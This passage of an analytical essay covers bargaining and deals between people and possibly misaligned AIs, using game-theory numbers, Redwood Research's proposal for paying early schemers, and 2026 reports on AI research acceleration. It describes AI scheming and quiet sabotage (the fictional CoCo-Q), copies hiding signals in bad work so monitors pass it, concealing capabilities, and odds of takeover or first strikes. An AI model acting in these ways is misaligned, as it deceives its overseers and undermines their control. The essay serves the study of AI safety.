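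The argument that sparing people would take little from the AI therefore assumes that the AI values their survival more than the little it would give up, and that it can wait without losing much. An impatient AI might lose a great deal by waiting a month, and so might one racing against other AIs. Christiano thinks a war between AIs is the most likely reason people would die after a takeover, because a few days' head start could decide who gets most of the resources. A weaker AI might also kill large numbers of people to win. The argument works best for a single AI that has already won, which is the kind of AI that trade is least likely to restrain.

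*Notes on fatalities* very roughly estimates that if misaligned AIs took over, there would be about an 85 percent chance that they cared at least slightly about keeping people alive, and that about half of all people would die on average, with a 25 percent chance of extinction. The survivors would have lost control of their future and might be living in shelters while the AIs destroyed the rest of the biosphere, which is much less than a lasting settlement is supposed to secure.

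### How powerful an AI would have to be

Salib and Goldstein think trade would restrain all but an extremely powerful AI. An AI would have nothing to gain from people's work only if it had practically all the time, computing power and energy it could use, if it was short of something people also need, or if people couldn't do any of the jobs it wanted to hand over. They suggest laws that would keep people useful for longer, such as a ban on AIs improving at valuable tasks that people still do better. People could also learn new skills, guided by what AIs offered to pay for. But they worry that jobs might disappear within years rather than decades, faster than people could retrain.

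Yudkowsky and Soares argue that trade would stop protecting people at a much lower threshold, once an AI can win a conflict with little loss and can build machines that do human work with fewer resources than a person needs. Such an AI could still be short of computing power and energy and could still benefit from trade, but it would attack because it would gain more by taking people's resources.

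The two accounts differ because Salib and Goldstein ask when an AI would stop gaining from trade, while Yudkowsky and Soares ask when it would gain more by seizing resources. For an AI that could win while losing almost nothing, the second question is the one that matters. Trade might still restrain it while it was short of chips and needed people to run the mines, factories and power plants that supply them. Once it could run all of these itself, the gains from trade would probably be too small to hold it back. A moderately powerful AI would also have to weigh what it might lose in a fight, so even modest gains from trade could be enough to keep it from attacking.

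## Promises that fail when one side is growing stronger

An AI that would lose something in a fight with people has a reason to settle with them now. The settlement can last only if both sides will still want to keep it once the AI has grown stronger, and both can see that in advance. Political scientists have long studied this problem between states, and their explanation of why such settlements fail doesn't require either side to be foolish or malicious.

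### The room for a deal

Because fighting destroys value, two sides can nearly always find a settlement that both prefer to war. In Salib and Goldstein's example, people and AIs each have an even chance of winning a war that would destroy 20 percent of everything. The winner takes the other 80 percent, so each side can expect 40 percent on average from fighting. If they don't fight, each can take 40 percent and they still have 20 percent to divide. The divisions that both sides prefer to war form the bargaining range, which is as wide as the share that war would destroy.

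Unequal odds change which deals both sides prefer to war, but such deals still exist. If war destroys 20 percent of what is being divided and the AI has a 30 percent chance of winning, the AI can expect 0.3 × 80, or 24 percent, from war, and people can expect 56 percent. Any deal that gives the AI between 24 and 44 percent is better for both. Fearon (1995) showed in *Rationalist explanations for war* that such deals exist under very broad conditions, which makes it puzzling that rational states ever fight.

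People and the AI may fight because they disagree about who would win. If war would destroy 20 percent of what is at stake and each side puts its own chance of winning at 70 percent, each expects 56 percent from war, and no deal can give both that much. With that loss from war, no deal is possible once the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 125 percent. In a separate 2025 paper, *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein argues that such disagreement is especially likely between people and AIs. A test score doesn't translate into a chance of winning a war, and no such war has ever happened. People who think of AIs as tools may assume that they can't lose, and each side could gain by bluffing.

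Two sides that agree exactly about the odds may still fight because of a commitment problem. Both would prefer a deal to war, but the deal fails because one of them will later have a reason to break it and nobody will be able to stop it. This can happen when a rival is growing stronger, when whoever strikes first has a large advantage, or when the two sides are bargaining over something that would make its owner stronger in later disputes. Fearon described these as three separate problems. Powell (2006), another political scientist, argues that they share the same basic mechanism, in which one side could demand more later than it can now and has no way to commit itself not to.

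Goldstein expects this problem to be severe with AIs. Their abilities grow as they are trained with more data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and they may eventually improve themselves.

### When the AI's odds rise from 30 to 90 percent

To illustrate the problem with invented numbers, suppose people and an AI have 100 units to divide in every year of peace. A war at any time would leave the winner with 80 units a year from then on. The AI's chance of winning is 30 percent now and will rise to 90 percent on a date both sides can foresee.

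| | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's odds of winning | 30% | 90% |
| What the AI can expect from war, per year | 24 | 72 |
| What people can expect from war, per year | 56 | 8 |
| The most people can get from a deal, per year | 76 | 28 |

If the two sides could sign a permanent deal today, they could agree to give people 60 units a year and the AI 40, which would be better for both than fighting now. But after the shift, the AI could expect 72 units a year from war, so it would no longer accept 40. It would demand at least 72, leaving people with at most 28. People can foresee this, and 28 is half of what they can expect from fighting now.

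The AI could try to make up for this by taking less before the shift. At most, it can take nothing and let people have all 100 units a year. If the shift is ten years away, people would then get 1,000 units before it and up to 28 a year after it.

| Years people count after the shift | What people can expect from fighting now | The most people can get from a deal |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,120 | 1,280 |
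| 15 | 1,400 | 1,420 |
| 20 | 1,680 | 1,560 |
| 50 | 3,360 | 2,400 |

In general, no deal can satisfy people if the time after the shift lasts more than about 1.6 times as long as the time before it. The AI would accept the terms in the last column, which give it nothing for ten years and at least 72 units a year from then on. But even giving people everything for those ten years would not be enough to satisfy them.

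People usually care less about the distant future, which gives the AI a better chance of securing peace. With the shift ten years away, people who discounted future gains by more than about 5 percent a year would prefer the deal. If the shift were two years away, the threshold would be about 28 percent. A fast shift is more dangerous than a slow one because people have less time to benefit from the deal before it happens. Goldstein adds that the weakening side has less time to build strength, find allies or come to terms. He also cites later work by Fearon suggesting that rational sides may be able to bargain peacefully through a continuous shift, though the weakening side has to keep making concessions.

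The size of the shift matters too. If the AI's odds rose from 30 percent to only 50 percent, it could expect 40 units a year from war, so a deal could still give people up to 60. People can expect only 56 from fighting now, so they would have no reason to fight, however long the later period lasted. With these numbers, peace is possible for any rise of up to 25 percentage points.

The calculation assumes that people care only about the average result. Fighting now carries a 30 percent chance of losing everything, perhaps including their lives, so people might reasonably prefer a smaller but certain share. They would if 28 units a year were worth more to them than 70 percent of what 80 units are worth. However, 28 is the most they could hope for. An AI that drove a hard bargain could hold them to 8, which is all they could expect from fighting after the shift. Even if that AI gave people everything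 before the shift, it couldn't satisfy them if the later period lasted about as long as the earlier one.

With a high-power AI, the range of deals that both sides would prefer to war is very narrow. If the AI had a 99 percent chance of winning and the war destroyed only 1 percent of everything, people could get at most 2 units a year from any deal.

### Why each side might strike first

An AI that is growing stronger can't make a believable promise to stay peaceful. It may fully intend to keep the 60–40 deal, but people know that it will later be able to get more by breaking the deal and that nobody will be able to punish it. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would have the kind of honor that might hold it to its word. Even if some AIs did, people would need a way to tell which ones.

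People therefore have a reason to attack while they are still likely to win. Goldstein notes that some scholars think Germany went to war in 1914 partly to stop Russia from growing relatively stronger. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to keep Iraq from developing nuclear weapons. A company could stop an AI from growing stronger simply by deleting it.

Attacking is most tempting for people when the AI is weakest. If the AI had a 1 percent chance of winning and stopping it would destroy 1 percent of everything, people could expect 98 units a year from attacking, far more than the 28 they would accept later. An AI that understood this would have good reason to doubt any kindness people showed it. Even if people made their promise sincerely, they would gain by breaking it before the AI grew strong enough to make them keep it.

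The AI might respond by striking first or by hiding how capable it was. If it looked weaker than it was, it could reach the shift in power before people saw any need to act. People who suspected this would trust its test results less, which would also make the two sides more likely to disagree about their odds in a conflict.

Salib and Goldstein think contract rights avoid this trap, because it comes from dividing a fixed amount and trade creates new value. Trade does weaken people's motive to strike. If working with AIs doubled the total to be divided after the shift, people's 28 percent would be worth 56 percent of the original total, as much as they could expect from fighting now. If they could delete the AI while losing almost nothing, the total would have to grow to about three and a half times its original size to match what they would get by striking. Many people expect advanced AI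 to bring more growth than that.

But growth gives the AI a reason to keep its side of the deal only if the growth depends on people's work. If the AI could produce just as much alone, it would still demand at least 72 percent. Trade can therefore remove people's reason to strike early without making the AI's promise any more reliable.

### How a known end undoes earlier cooperation

A foreseeable shift in power can also destroy cooperation long before it arrives. Suppose people and an AI both know that in ten years the AI will be able to win easily, and that it will then attack no matter how people have treated it. In year nine, people gain nothing by staying on good terms with it, because restraint won't prevent the attack, so they do better to strike first. The AI can foresee this, so it does better to strike in year eight. People can foresee that too, and the same reasoning leads back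 to the first year.

Game theorists call this backward induction. Salib and Goldstein note that it gives a more formal version of their argument against promises of decent treatment.

Backward induction needs strong assumptions. Both sides must know the date, each must expect the other to reason the same way, and attacking must be better than one more year of peace. If either side is unsure about any of these, cooperation may last for some time.

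Two sides that don't trust each other can still deal honestly without a court if they are likely enough to trade again. In the sale described earlier, with no court to enforce it, honest dealing by both sides brings each of them 3, cheating an honest partner brings 5, and not trading brings 1. If both sides know a sale is their last, both cheat. But if there is always a chance of another sale, and anyone who is cheated refuses to trade honestly again, honest dealing pays when that chance is above one half.

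Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI that is growing stronger reaches the last round once people can no longer make it regret cheating. Trade might continue after that, so a high chance of another sale wouldn't keep the AI honest. The AI also wouldn't need to know in advance when that point would come.

While courts work, they protect each contract from this problem because the penalty for cheating comes soon after. An AI therefore has a reason to deliver on one sale even if it doesn't value future sales. The larger peace has no such protection, so it still depends on what each side expects to happen later.

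### Keeping the shift small

One response is to limit how much the AI's odds rise. Goldstein recommends capping improvements in AI capabilities and measuring them better. In the example, a cap that held the AI's odds at 55 percent would let people get as much from a later deal as from fighting now. Salib and Goldstein would make AIs' rights conditional on a duty not to improve themselves without human oversight. They would base the penalty on how far a violation moved the AI towards becoming uncontrollable, because a violation might do no immediate harm.

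An AI might even prefer such a cap. If the alternative were an immediate war, in which it could expect 24 units a year, it would do much better to stop at 55 percent and collect 44. Goldstein is less hopeful. He compares self-improvement to strategic territory such as the Golan Heights, which makes whoever holds it stronger in the next dispute. Any compromise that lets an AI improve a little also makes it a little more powerful, whereas an agreement to install an off-switch makes it weaker.

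A shift in power makes these bargains harder but not impossible, because small shifts leave room for a deal. Hidden growth is a greater difficulty, because an AI that expects to reach 90 percent unnoticed has no reason to accept a cap of 55. People would have to be able to detect hidden improvements. The cap would also have to cover successors and rival companies' models, since people gain little from restraining one AI if another soon becomes strong enough to win.

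People could also make victory worth less to an AI. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would automatically cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI attacked. They think this would greatly harm an AI's interests while only modestly impeding human flourishing. In the example, if people could make a war after the shift destroy a little over half of what the AI wanted, even an AI with a 90 percent chance of winning would accept 44 units a year, and people would gain nothing by fighting early.

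People could deter an AI from attacking by threatening to destroy the chip factories it needs, but only if the system for doing so survives until they need it. An AI that could disable the system, or quickly rebuild the chip industry, would not be deterred for long. People might also be tempted to use the threat to extract better terms, which would give the AI a reason to get rid of the system even if it had no plans to attack. The threat would work best against an AI that was strong enough to win but still needed the existing factories.

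### Making people's promises believable

People's promises have the same weakness when people are the ones gaining power. Many of the AIs that people might make deals with will soon be obsolete. Once such an AI has admitted to sabotage or shown its developers how it deceives them, it has nothing left to withhold. The developers could then delete it and keep the money they promised. Promises of small payments are easier to believe because breaking them saves little, but an AI that wants more needs some other assurance.

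An AI that is paid in advance doesn't need to trust people to pay it later. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that an offer is worth a fifth as much to an AI as everything it could seize, and that the AI thinks there is a 50 percent chance people will honor the offer. The AI attacks if its chance of winning is above 10 percent. If people pay in full first, and the AI would lose the payment in a failed attack, the threshold rises to 20 percent.

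The payment only restrains the AI while it still has something to lose. If it has already used the computing time it received, people can't threaten to take that time away. If it has saved the money, it may be able to spend it on improving its odds of defecting successfully. A payment that raised the AI's threshold for defecting by ten points and its odds of success by fifteen would leave people less safe. People who pay first also have to trust the AI to do what it promised, so the method suits work that they can check quickly.

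Once a company has given the money to a foundation like the one Redwood Research proposes, it can't simply take it back. This would help most if the company got new managers or ran short of money.

A fund held by trustees would protect the AI less against a government than against the company. Officials may not let a private company bargain with a system it knows to be misaligned, and a later law could ban the payment or seize the fund. Trustees could also decide that what the AI wants is harmful. The AI would probably be in storage by then and unable to object. It therefore also has to trust the courts and whoever makes the law.

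The foundation makes the AI's own promises more believable only if it pays out late enough for people to verify what the AI did. Paying later gives people more time to check, but gives the AI more reason to worry that something will go wrong.

An AI might doubt that an offer is real, because developers test models in invented situations and control what models see and remember. A model offered money to admit misalignment might suspect that it is in an experiment and that nobody will pay.

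Suppose only one such offer in a hundred is genuine, and the AI can't tell which. It should then put its chance of being paid at no more than 1 percent. If developers made nine-tenths fewer fake offers, that estimate could rise to only about 9 percent. It could reach 50 percent only if they made no more than one fake offer for every genuine one. A developer that is honest most of the time may therefore gain very little.

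Under one of three policies proposed in Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, a company would not lie to its models about deals or test them with fake ones. It could still run other deceptive tests, such as giving a model what looks like a chance to escape. According to the proposal, it is hard to say which tests are too similar to a deal. A company also can't stop customers from making false offers, though it could train its models to remember that users may be lying. That is harder when customers can retrain the model themselves.

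Under another policy, the company would reserve a particular string of text and promise never to lie to a model when that string appears. The company would filter the string out of customers' messages and use it only for statements it had checked. Redwood Research considered a cryptographic key instead, but doesn't know of a way for a language model to verify one without outside tools, which people could tamper with. The model learns from the company which string to trust, so the string is useful only if the model already trusts the company. Someone who stole the model could also use the string.

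Under the remaining policy, the company would compensate an AI that harmed its own interests by helping people, particularly if they had deceived it. The company would save the model and the relevant records, and investigate later with help from more advanced AIs that it could trust. An AI that believed this could treat any offer as if it were genuine, because it would expect compensation even if the offer turned out to be a test. But the AI would have to believe that people will keep control, build trustworthy AIs and still want to compensate it.

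All three policies are better at showing that an offer is genuine today than at ensuring that people will honor it years later. A company can be honest about its intentions in 2027 and have different owners in 2035. Later models will probably learn from their training data how earlier ones fared, so a company that wants more deals has a reason to keep its promises. That reason disappears when the company no longer needs deals, which is another case of cooperation failing because the relationship is expected to end.

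The two sides can avoid some of these problems by completing the exchange before power shifts much in either direction. For example, a company could reward a model with computing time on the same day that the model points out a hidden flaw in some code. The company can check the flaw and the model can use the computing time right away, so neither has to predict what the other will want in ten years.

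Quick deals work only for things people can check. People can confirm that a flaw exists, or that a model now solves easily graded problems it had been deliberately failing, but they can't confirm on the same day that it has given up a plan to take over. An AI with long-term ambitions may also see little value in a few hours of computing time. It would rather have money to invest or the freedom to act on its own, which are the payments most likely to make it more dangerous. Quick deals are most useful with an AI that wants something soon or has something specific to offer.

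**Political rights.** Goldstein suggests letting AIs take part in democratic politics, either as citizens of existing countries or in a democratic state of their own. AIs that could vote would be better able to stop people from taking away the AIs' rights. But an AI can copy itself, and if every copy had a vote, people might soon lose every election. Giving a vote to each model instead of each copy would limit this, but AIs might then think their rights were insecure again. As with territory, giving away some political power affects every later bargain.

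An AI could also receive a claim that pays out only if people are still in control. Suppose the claim is to 10 percent of all future resources, and the AI thinks there is a 60 percent chance that people will stay in control and a 50 percent chance that they will then pay. The claim's expected value is 3 percent of all future resources. If the AI could raise people's chance of staying in control to 80 percent by helping them, the expected value would rise to 4 percent. Unlike money the AI has already received, the claim gives it a reason to want people to stay in control.

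This works well when the main danger comes from a different AI, such as a successor with other goals, but less well when the AI itself can win. An AI that values resources linearly and has a 90 percent chance of winning would prefer war, with an expected gain of 72 units, to a guaranteed 10. A risk-averse AI might accept the 10, but it would still have to trust people's promise more than its own chances of winning.

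Nobody today can promise a share of all future resources. A company doesn't own them, and a government can't reliably bind its successors. If people stayed in control, they might learn that the AI had wanted something they found repugnant, and nobody could make them pay. A company could offer a smaller version now by putting some of its own shares in a foundation. The AI would gain if the company did well, but it could lose everything if the company failed while people stayed in control.

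## What a delay is worth, and deals with AIs too weak to win

A settlement with an AI that is growing stronger has to hold after the AI becomes able to break it. This is less of a problem with an AI that newer models will soon replace. If that AI never becomes able to win, its cooperation has to last only until people have learned or built something that makes them safer from later AIs.

Redwood Research's proposal for deals with early misaligned AIs relies on this difference. An early AI has at most about a 1 percent chance of gaining lasting control, meaning either total domination or a large share of power.

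### What an early AI could sell

Under a deal, CoCo-Q, the model in Redwood Research's fictional scenario, could stop its sabotage, show how it deceives its developers, and report the security holes it knows of in its data center. If the company uses some copies of the model to check the work of others, a copy could hide a signal in bad work so that the checker lets it through. CoCo-Q could reveal those signals too.

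One reader of the proposal thinks much of the benefit may come from learning that the AI is misaligned. If a model that everyone trusted responded to a serious offer by revealing months of sabotage, its developers might be too scared to use it widely. They would lose some of its help, but they would probably spend far more on safety and accept slower progress. A bare confession might not convince skeptics, so a company could pay a little for an admission and much more for strong evidence.

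Redwood Research argues that even an AI that values every unit of resources equally might accept a deal. It has almost no chance of winning by itself, but its help could make a large difference to whether a later AI wins. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a deal changes who ends up in control as follows:

| Who ends up in control | Without a deal | With a deal |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 80% |
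| A later misaligned AI | 39% | 20% |
| The early AI | 1% | 0% |

People could promise the early AI a share of all future resources if they stay in control. They would gain from promising any share below 25 percent, because 75 percent of 0.80 is 0.60, which is what they could expect without a deal. If the AI thought there was a 50 percent chance that they would keep the promise, it would want a share above 2.5 percent, since 0.80 × 0.5 × 0.025 is 1 percent, its own expectation without a deal. Any share between 2.5 and 25 percent would therefore benefit both sides, and a risk-averse AI's minimum would be much lower.

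The room for a deal depends on how much the AI's help is worth. If it raised people's chances only from 60 to 62 percent, the most they could offer and the least the AI would accept would both be about 3.2 percent, leaving nothing to bargain over. Redwood Research therefore expects deals to be most useful with an AI that is consistently undermining safety work, because cooperating would change that AI's behavior the most.

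### What the AI could do instead

An early AI that turns down a deal gains only if a successor takes control, or helps a later one do so, and the AI that ends up in control is willing to serve the early AI's goals.

The early AI can influence whether the first condition holds. Most ambitiously, it could hack the company and take control of it. It could also run unauthorized copies of itself inside the company, influence employees or work with spies. The least risky option is to write insecure software and do poor safety research, so that a later AI can defeat the company more easily. CoCo-Q's quiet sabotage is an example of this last option.

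The second condition is harder to meet. Redwood Research considers three ways a successor might come to serve the early AI's goals and finds all of them unpromising.

A successor might happen to share an AI's goals, though this would not help an AI that cares only about itself. Redwood Research adds that many misaligned AIs may not know what they would want after thinking it over, which makes it harder to predict whether another AI would agree with them.

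A commenter disputes that last point, arguing that an AI could be unsure of its own values and still expect misaligned AIs to arrive at similar ones on reflection. Another argues that the AI's own existence is evidence that training can produce its goals, so training may well produce them again. Redwood Research accepts this as a reason to expect some accidental similarity. How much to expect probably depends on the goal. An AI could reasonably expect the next model to have a goal similar to its own if it wanted to gather all available energy so that it could answer more questions, but not if it wanted every chimpanzee to have six fingers on its right hand.

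The difference greatly changes the share people must promise. In the example, suppose the early AI thinks the later AI has a 10 percent chance of sharing its goals. Refusing is then worth 1 percent plus a tenth of 39 percent, or 4.9 percent. If it accepts, it still has a tenth of the later AI's remaining 20 percent, or 2 percent, so it needs a promised share of about 7.25 percent instead of 2.5. If it thinks the chance of shared goals is above about 47 percent, it will refuse even 25 percent, the most people could offer.

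A company could reduce what it must offer in a deal by training each generation of models differently, for example by rewriting all the material that shapes a model's character. Larger changes would reduce it further, but they are expensive and could introduce problems that the company hasn't learned to handle. One commenter suggests a cheaper option, in which a company trains some smaller models only to study scheming, deliberately trains them differently from its products, and offers them deals. These models would be most useful for producing evidence of misalignment, though they might also check other models' work.

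A successor that wins might repay the early AI for its help, but the two can't agree on terms beforehand because the successor doesn't exist yet. Redwood Research, with some hesitation, compares the early AI to someone in a besieged city who considers betraying it in the hope that the conquering army will be grateful. Such traitors have had mixed results. People are in a better position than the successor because they can negotiate with the early AI now. They may also need to make a deal with only one AI or a few, whereas a city might have had to buy off many potential traitors.

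**Control over training.** The early AI might help train its successor and try to give it the right goals. Its chances depend on how much of the training the company lets it do, which could range from grading a new model's answers to running the whole process. Redwood Research doubts that an AI would succeed at something its developers have just failed to do, especially if it had to work in secret and with less feedback. The AI also may not know which goals to pass on. It could avoid this problem by making the successor loyal to itself, but this would be hard to hide.

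This last set of obstacles shrinks as AIs take over more of the research. An AI that designs the training, runs it and checks the results has much less need for secrecy, which is one reason an AI no longer counts as early once it can do all of that.

### How an early deal could fail

Redwood Research does not expect AIs to propose deals unless something has already prompted them to consider it, so it recommends that companies regularly ask their models about deals. Negotiating is riskier for the model than for the company, because the company keeps whatever it learns and the model by default forgets the conversation. Salib told Transformer that an AI could end up badly off even if a deal went roughly as planned. Once it had revealed itself, its developers might modify it or keep it out of use, and it would lose the chance to accomplish anything else.

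One reader of the proposal suggests a standing offer that avoids this. The company would announce that, once it has better tools, it will investigate each model's conduct and pay any model that passed up chances to sabotage research, or that tried harder to solve alignment than its real goals would have led it to. A misaligned model could accept the offer by behaving well. The company would get better work but no warning that the model was misaligned, since the model would never have to say so.

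A deal made in one conversation also has to govern the model's behavior in others. The company could have the model write a summary to include in its later instructions, or train the model on documents about the negotiation. Redwood Research thinks training would work best, reasoning that an AI able to coordinate with its copies against the company could probably also coordinate with them to keep a bargain.

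Some of the models that come forward may have nothing to offer. A model trained on news about deals with AIs might ask for one even though it had never held anything back, or one of the characters it can play might ask while the others knew nothing about it. Redwood Research tentatively suggests compensating only the AIs that really were scheming and could help, although it sees a case for making some deals more widely, partly to set a good precedent.

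Paying only schemers gives models a reason to scheme. Transformer describes a hypothetical company that offers $5,000 for each piece of verifiable evidence of past scheming. A model that learned of the offer in training might conclude that it should scheme, avoid detection and keep the evidence to sell. The standing offer creates less of this incentive, because a model that had never schemed would also qualify.

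A more basic objection is that a schemer would make agreements in bad faith. A commenter argues that AIs are useful to the extent that people give them power, and that once a misaligned AI has enough, it has no reason to honor the terms under which it gained that power. This is the treacherous turn again, and it doesn't apply to a model that reports a security hole today and goes into storage next year. But it would apply if the company found the model so helpful after the deal that it kept the model in service and gave it wider access, so a deal with an early AI depends on the company's willingness to retire it.

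The deal also requires that an early schemer exist. Redwood Research expects that if AIs capable of doing all AI research are schemers, weaker ones will have schemed earlier, but it does not give its argument for this. If scheming first appeared in a model like CoCo-R, people would have no weaker schemer to bargain with.

### Where "early" ends

Redwood Research uses full automation of AI research as a rough marker of when an AI stops being early, though it says the exact point is unclear. An AI that can do all of that work would probably also be better at planning a takeover.

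By that marker, the models of late 2026 were still early. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported in September that Anthropic estimated Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development. People therefore still led most of it.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic from the inside between August 12 and October 29. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). It attributed roughly 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI use, though that figure is very uncertain. Staff told METR that research still advanced mainly with AI assistance, and that contributions made entirely by AIs were likely to matter more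 soon.

Two announcements in November show how a company can say it has met its own threshold for automated research while its latest model still seems far from replacing its researchers. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic's safety policy gives two ways to meet the threshold. One is a model that could replace all of the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, which is close to Redwood Research's marker. The other is a doubling in the pace of progress, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of it. Anthropic said that Claude Mythos 5.2, released on November 9, did not seem close to the first. On November 10, it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

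On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI could not yet build its own successor but might be able to "in the near future". Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AIs build better AIs, less than a year away. METR saw no major obstacle that would stop progress over the following twelve months, but it had little confidence in that finding and had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times.

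Even people with access to internal data disagree about how fast research is going. Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR calculated from the private version that the factor was 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Zinner adds that most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

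Outsiders have less evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details could help others go faster. He also said that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to tell exactly how much.

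The company may also notice too late. Benchmark results reflect research that has already happened, and Anthropic has told investors that in the past it did not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. In May, METR (2026) also criticized an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking the chance that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. If that happens, the last stretch before the marker will pass more quickly than the earlier ones. If research goes twice as fast, two years of work will take one, leaving half as much time to make deals with early AIs.

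Full automation of research is only a proxy for the AI's odds of winning, which nobody can measure to within 1 percent. A company that automated all its research under strict checks might keep those odds low, while a careless one might let them rise much sooner. Companies that want to make deals with early AIs therefore have good reason to offer those deals well before full automation appears near.

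Amodei's November 30 essay included a rule that could help. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it to make future models more capable, though alignment, security and safety work are exempt. That would give the company two weeks to test a new model and offer it a deal before the model could influence its successor's abilities. The model could still do safety research, which is where CoCo-Q did its damage. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company can check whether it follows the rule, and that the company decides what counts as safety work.

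### Rights that make an AI stronger

An early AI whose payment stays with a foundation gains little power from the deal. Contract and property rights are different because they are meant to let an AI earn and spend. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that an AI could use the money to buy data and computing power to make itself more capable. It could also buy weapons or political influence, as people do.

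They name three conditions under which rights would make people less safe:

1. The AI is moderately powerful when it receives the rights.
2. It can use the rights to increase its own power meaningfully.
3. Its power grows so much that it becomes a high-power AI, with no meaningful costs from attacking people and nothing to gain from trading with them.

If the first AI that people considered for rights were already high-power, granting rights would make no difference, because the AI would win with or without them. Rights would also change little for an AI that people could reliably control. Salib and Goldstein conclude that where rights do make a difference, they are more likely to reduce the danger than to increase it.

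The third condition is too strict, because the danger from an AI grows gradually as it gets stronger. If rights raised an AI's chance of winning from 20 to 60 percent, it would still risk a great deal by attacking and might still gain from trade. But people would be three times as likely to lose a conflict, whether it started from a misjudgment or because the AI stopped trusting them. An AI that became able to win with few losses might also attack while it was still gaining from trade.

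Their conclusion also depends on what an AI would do without rights. In their model, a moderately powerful AI without rights attacks immediately, so the worst that rights can do is delay a conflict that was coming anyway. But they note in a footnote that they use "immediate" loosely. As long as an AI can still strike first, time to plan makes its attack more effective, so an AI without rights might spend years preparing in secret. Giving that AI rights would make it richer without delaying its attack.

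Salib and Goldstein propose two remedies. The first is to attach duties to the rights. Besides forbidding AIs to improve themselves without human oversight, the law could bar them from investing in weapons or political influence. It could also require them to disclose information to regulators, log what they use computing power for, cooperate with monitoring and hand over copies of their weights.

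Salib and Goldstein warn that penalties heavy enough to deter AIs from breaking these rules could also make trade impossible for them. They expect the burden to be lighter for very capable AIs, which should find it easy to comply. But capable AIs should also find it easier to hide violations, for example by having a person buy something on their behalf, so the rules do little unless regulators can see what AIs are doing.

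The second remedy is to make people stronger too, since an AI's odds of winning depend on the strength of both sides. Salib and Goldstein observe that even an unreliable off-switch would help. If an AI would otherwise win 90 percent of the time, a switch that worked half the time would cut its chances to 45 percent. People might also use technology that AIs invent, such as brain-computer implants, to keep their work valuable. AIs that wanted better trading partners would have a reason to invest in this, as American firms invest in workers and factories abroad. In the long run, Salib and Goldstein hope that both sides will be so strong that a serious conflict would be too damaging for either to consider, as between superpowers.

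### How much the time has to achieve

Suppose a moderately powerful AI would win 20 percent of the time if it attacked now and 95 percent of the time if it attacked in a few years. Good treatment persuades it to wait. Let s be the chance that people remove the danger in the meantime, perhaps by learning how to change the AI's goals. They then lose only if they fail to remove it and the AI wins, so waiting makes them safer if

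(1 − s) × 0.95 < 0.20

Solving for s gives 1 − 0.20 / 0.95, or about 79 percent. If people have less than a 79 percent chance of solving the problem during the delay, they would have been safer facing the attack immediately.

That is a high chance of success to expect from a few years of research. The required chance falls if people can keep the AI from growing so strong. If its later odds of winning were 40 percent instead of 95, a 50 percent chance of solving the problem would be enough. The duties and defenses that Salib and Goldstein propose would therefore make a delay more valuable even if they could not prevent an eventual attack.

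The calculation also assumes that a failed early attack would end the danger. Salib and Goldstein suggest that people who survived such a conflict might wisely decline to build more dangerous AIs, but the survivors or a rival company might build one anyway. If there were still a 50 percent chance that a later AI would take control after a failed attack, facing the attack now would carry a total risk of 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.5, or 60 percent. The delay would then be worthwhile if people had more than about a 37 percent chance of solving the problem.

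The most important assumption is that the AI would otherwise attack now. Many AIs with a 20 percent chance of winning would wait for better odds, however people treated them. In that case the later attack is coming anyway, and good treatment helps if it even slightly improves people's chance of solving the problem.

| Chance that the AI attacks now without good treatment | Chance of solving the problem that good treatment must achieve |
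|---|---|
| 0% | More than 30% |
| 10% | More than 35% |
| 50% | More than 54% |
| 100% | More than 79% |

An early misaligned AI belongs near the top of this table. If it were certain to attack at once with a 1 percent chance of winning, people would do better to let it try and learn from the failure. By the first formula, a delay would be worthwhile only if they had about a 99 percent chance of solving the problem in the meantime. But an AI like CoCo-Q knows its chances are poor, so it doesn't attack. It works, sabotages a little and gives people no warning. A deal that persuaded it to expose its sabotage wouldn't postpone an attack, so it would be worth making if it even slightly raised people's chance of solving the problem, as long as it didn't strengthen the AI.

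Suppose now that good treatment strengthens the AI. It would have waited anyway, but rights and the wealth they bring raise its later odds of winning from 60 percent to 95. Without rights, people have a 30 percent chance of solving the problem, so they lose 0.70 × 0.60, or 42 percent of the time. With rights, they need about a 56 percent chance of solving it to be equally safe. If a foundation instead holds a payment until the AI is out of service, the later odds stay at 60 percent, so any improvement on the 30 percent chance is a gain.

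This comparison counts only the time gained, but contract rights are also supposed to give the AI a lasting reason for peace. Suppose rights leave people's chance of solving the problem at 30 percent. They would still make people safer if the AI had more than about a 37 percent chance of continuing to trade once it could win 95 percent of the time. Continued trade is most plausible while the AI still needs people's work.

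## Whether treatment changes motives: what experiments with language models show

The calculations so far assume that the AI's goals are fixed. If training and treatment also shape what an AI wants, a well-treated AI might leave people alone even when it was sure to win and had little to gain from trading with them.

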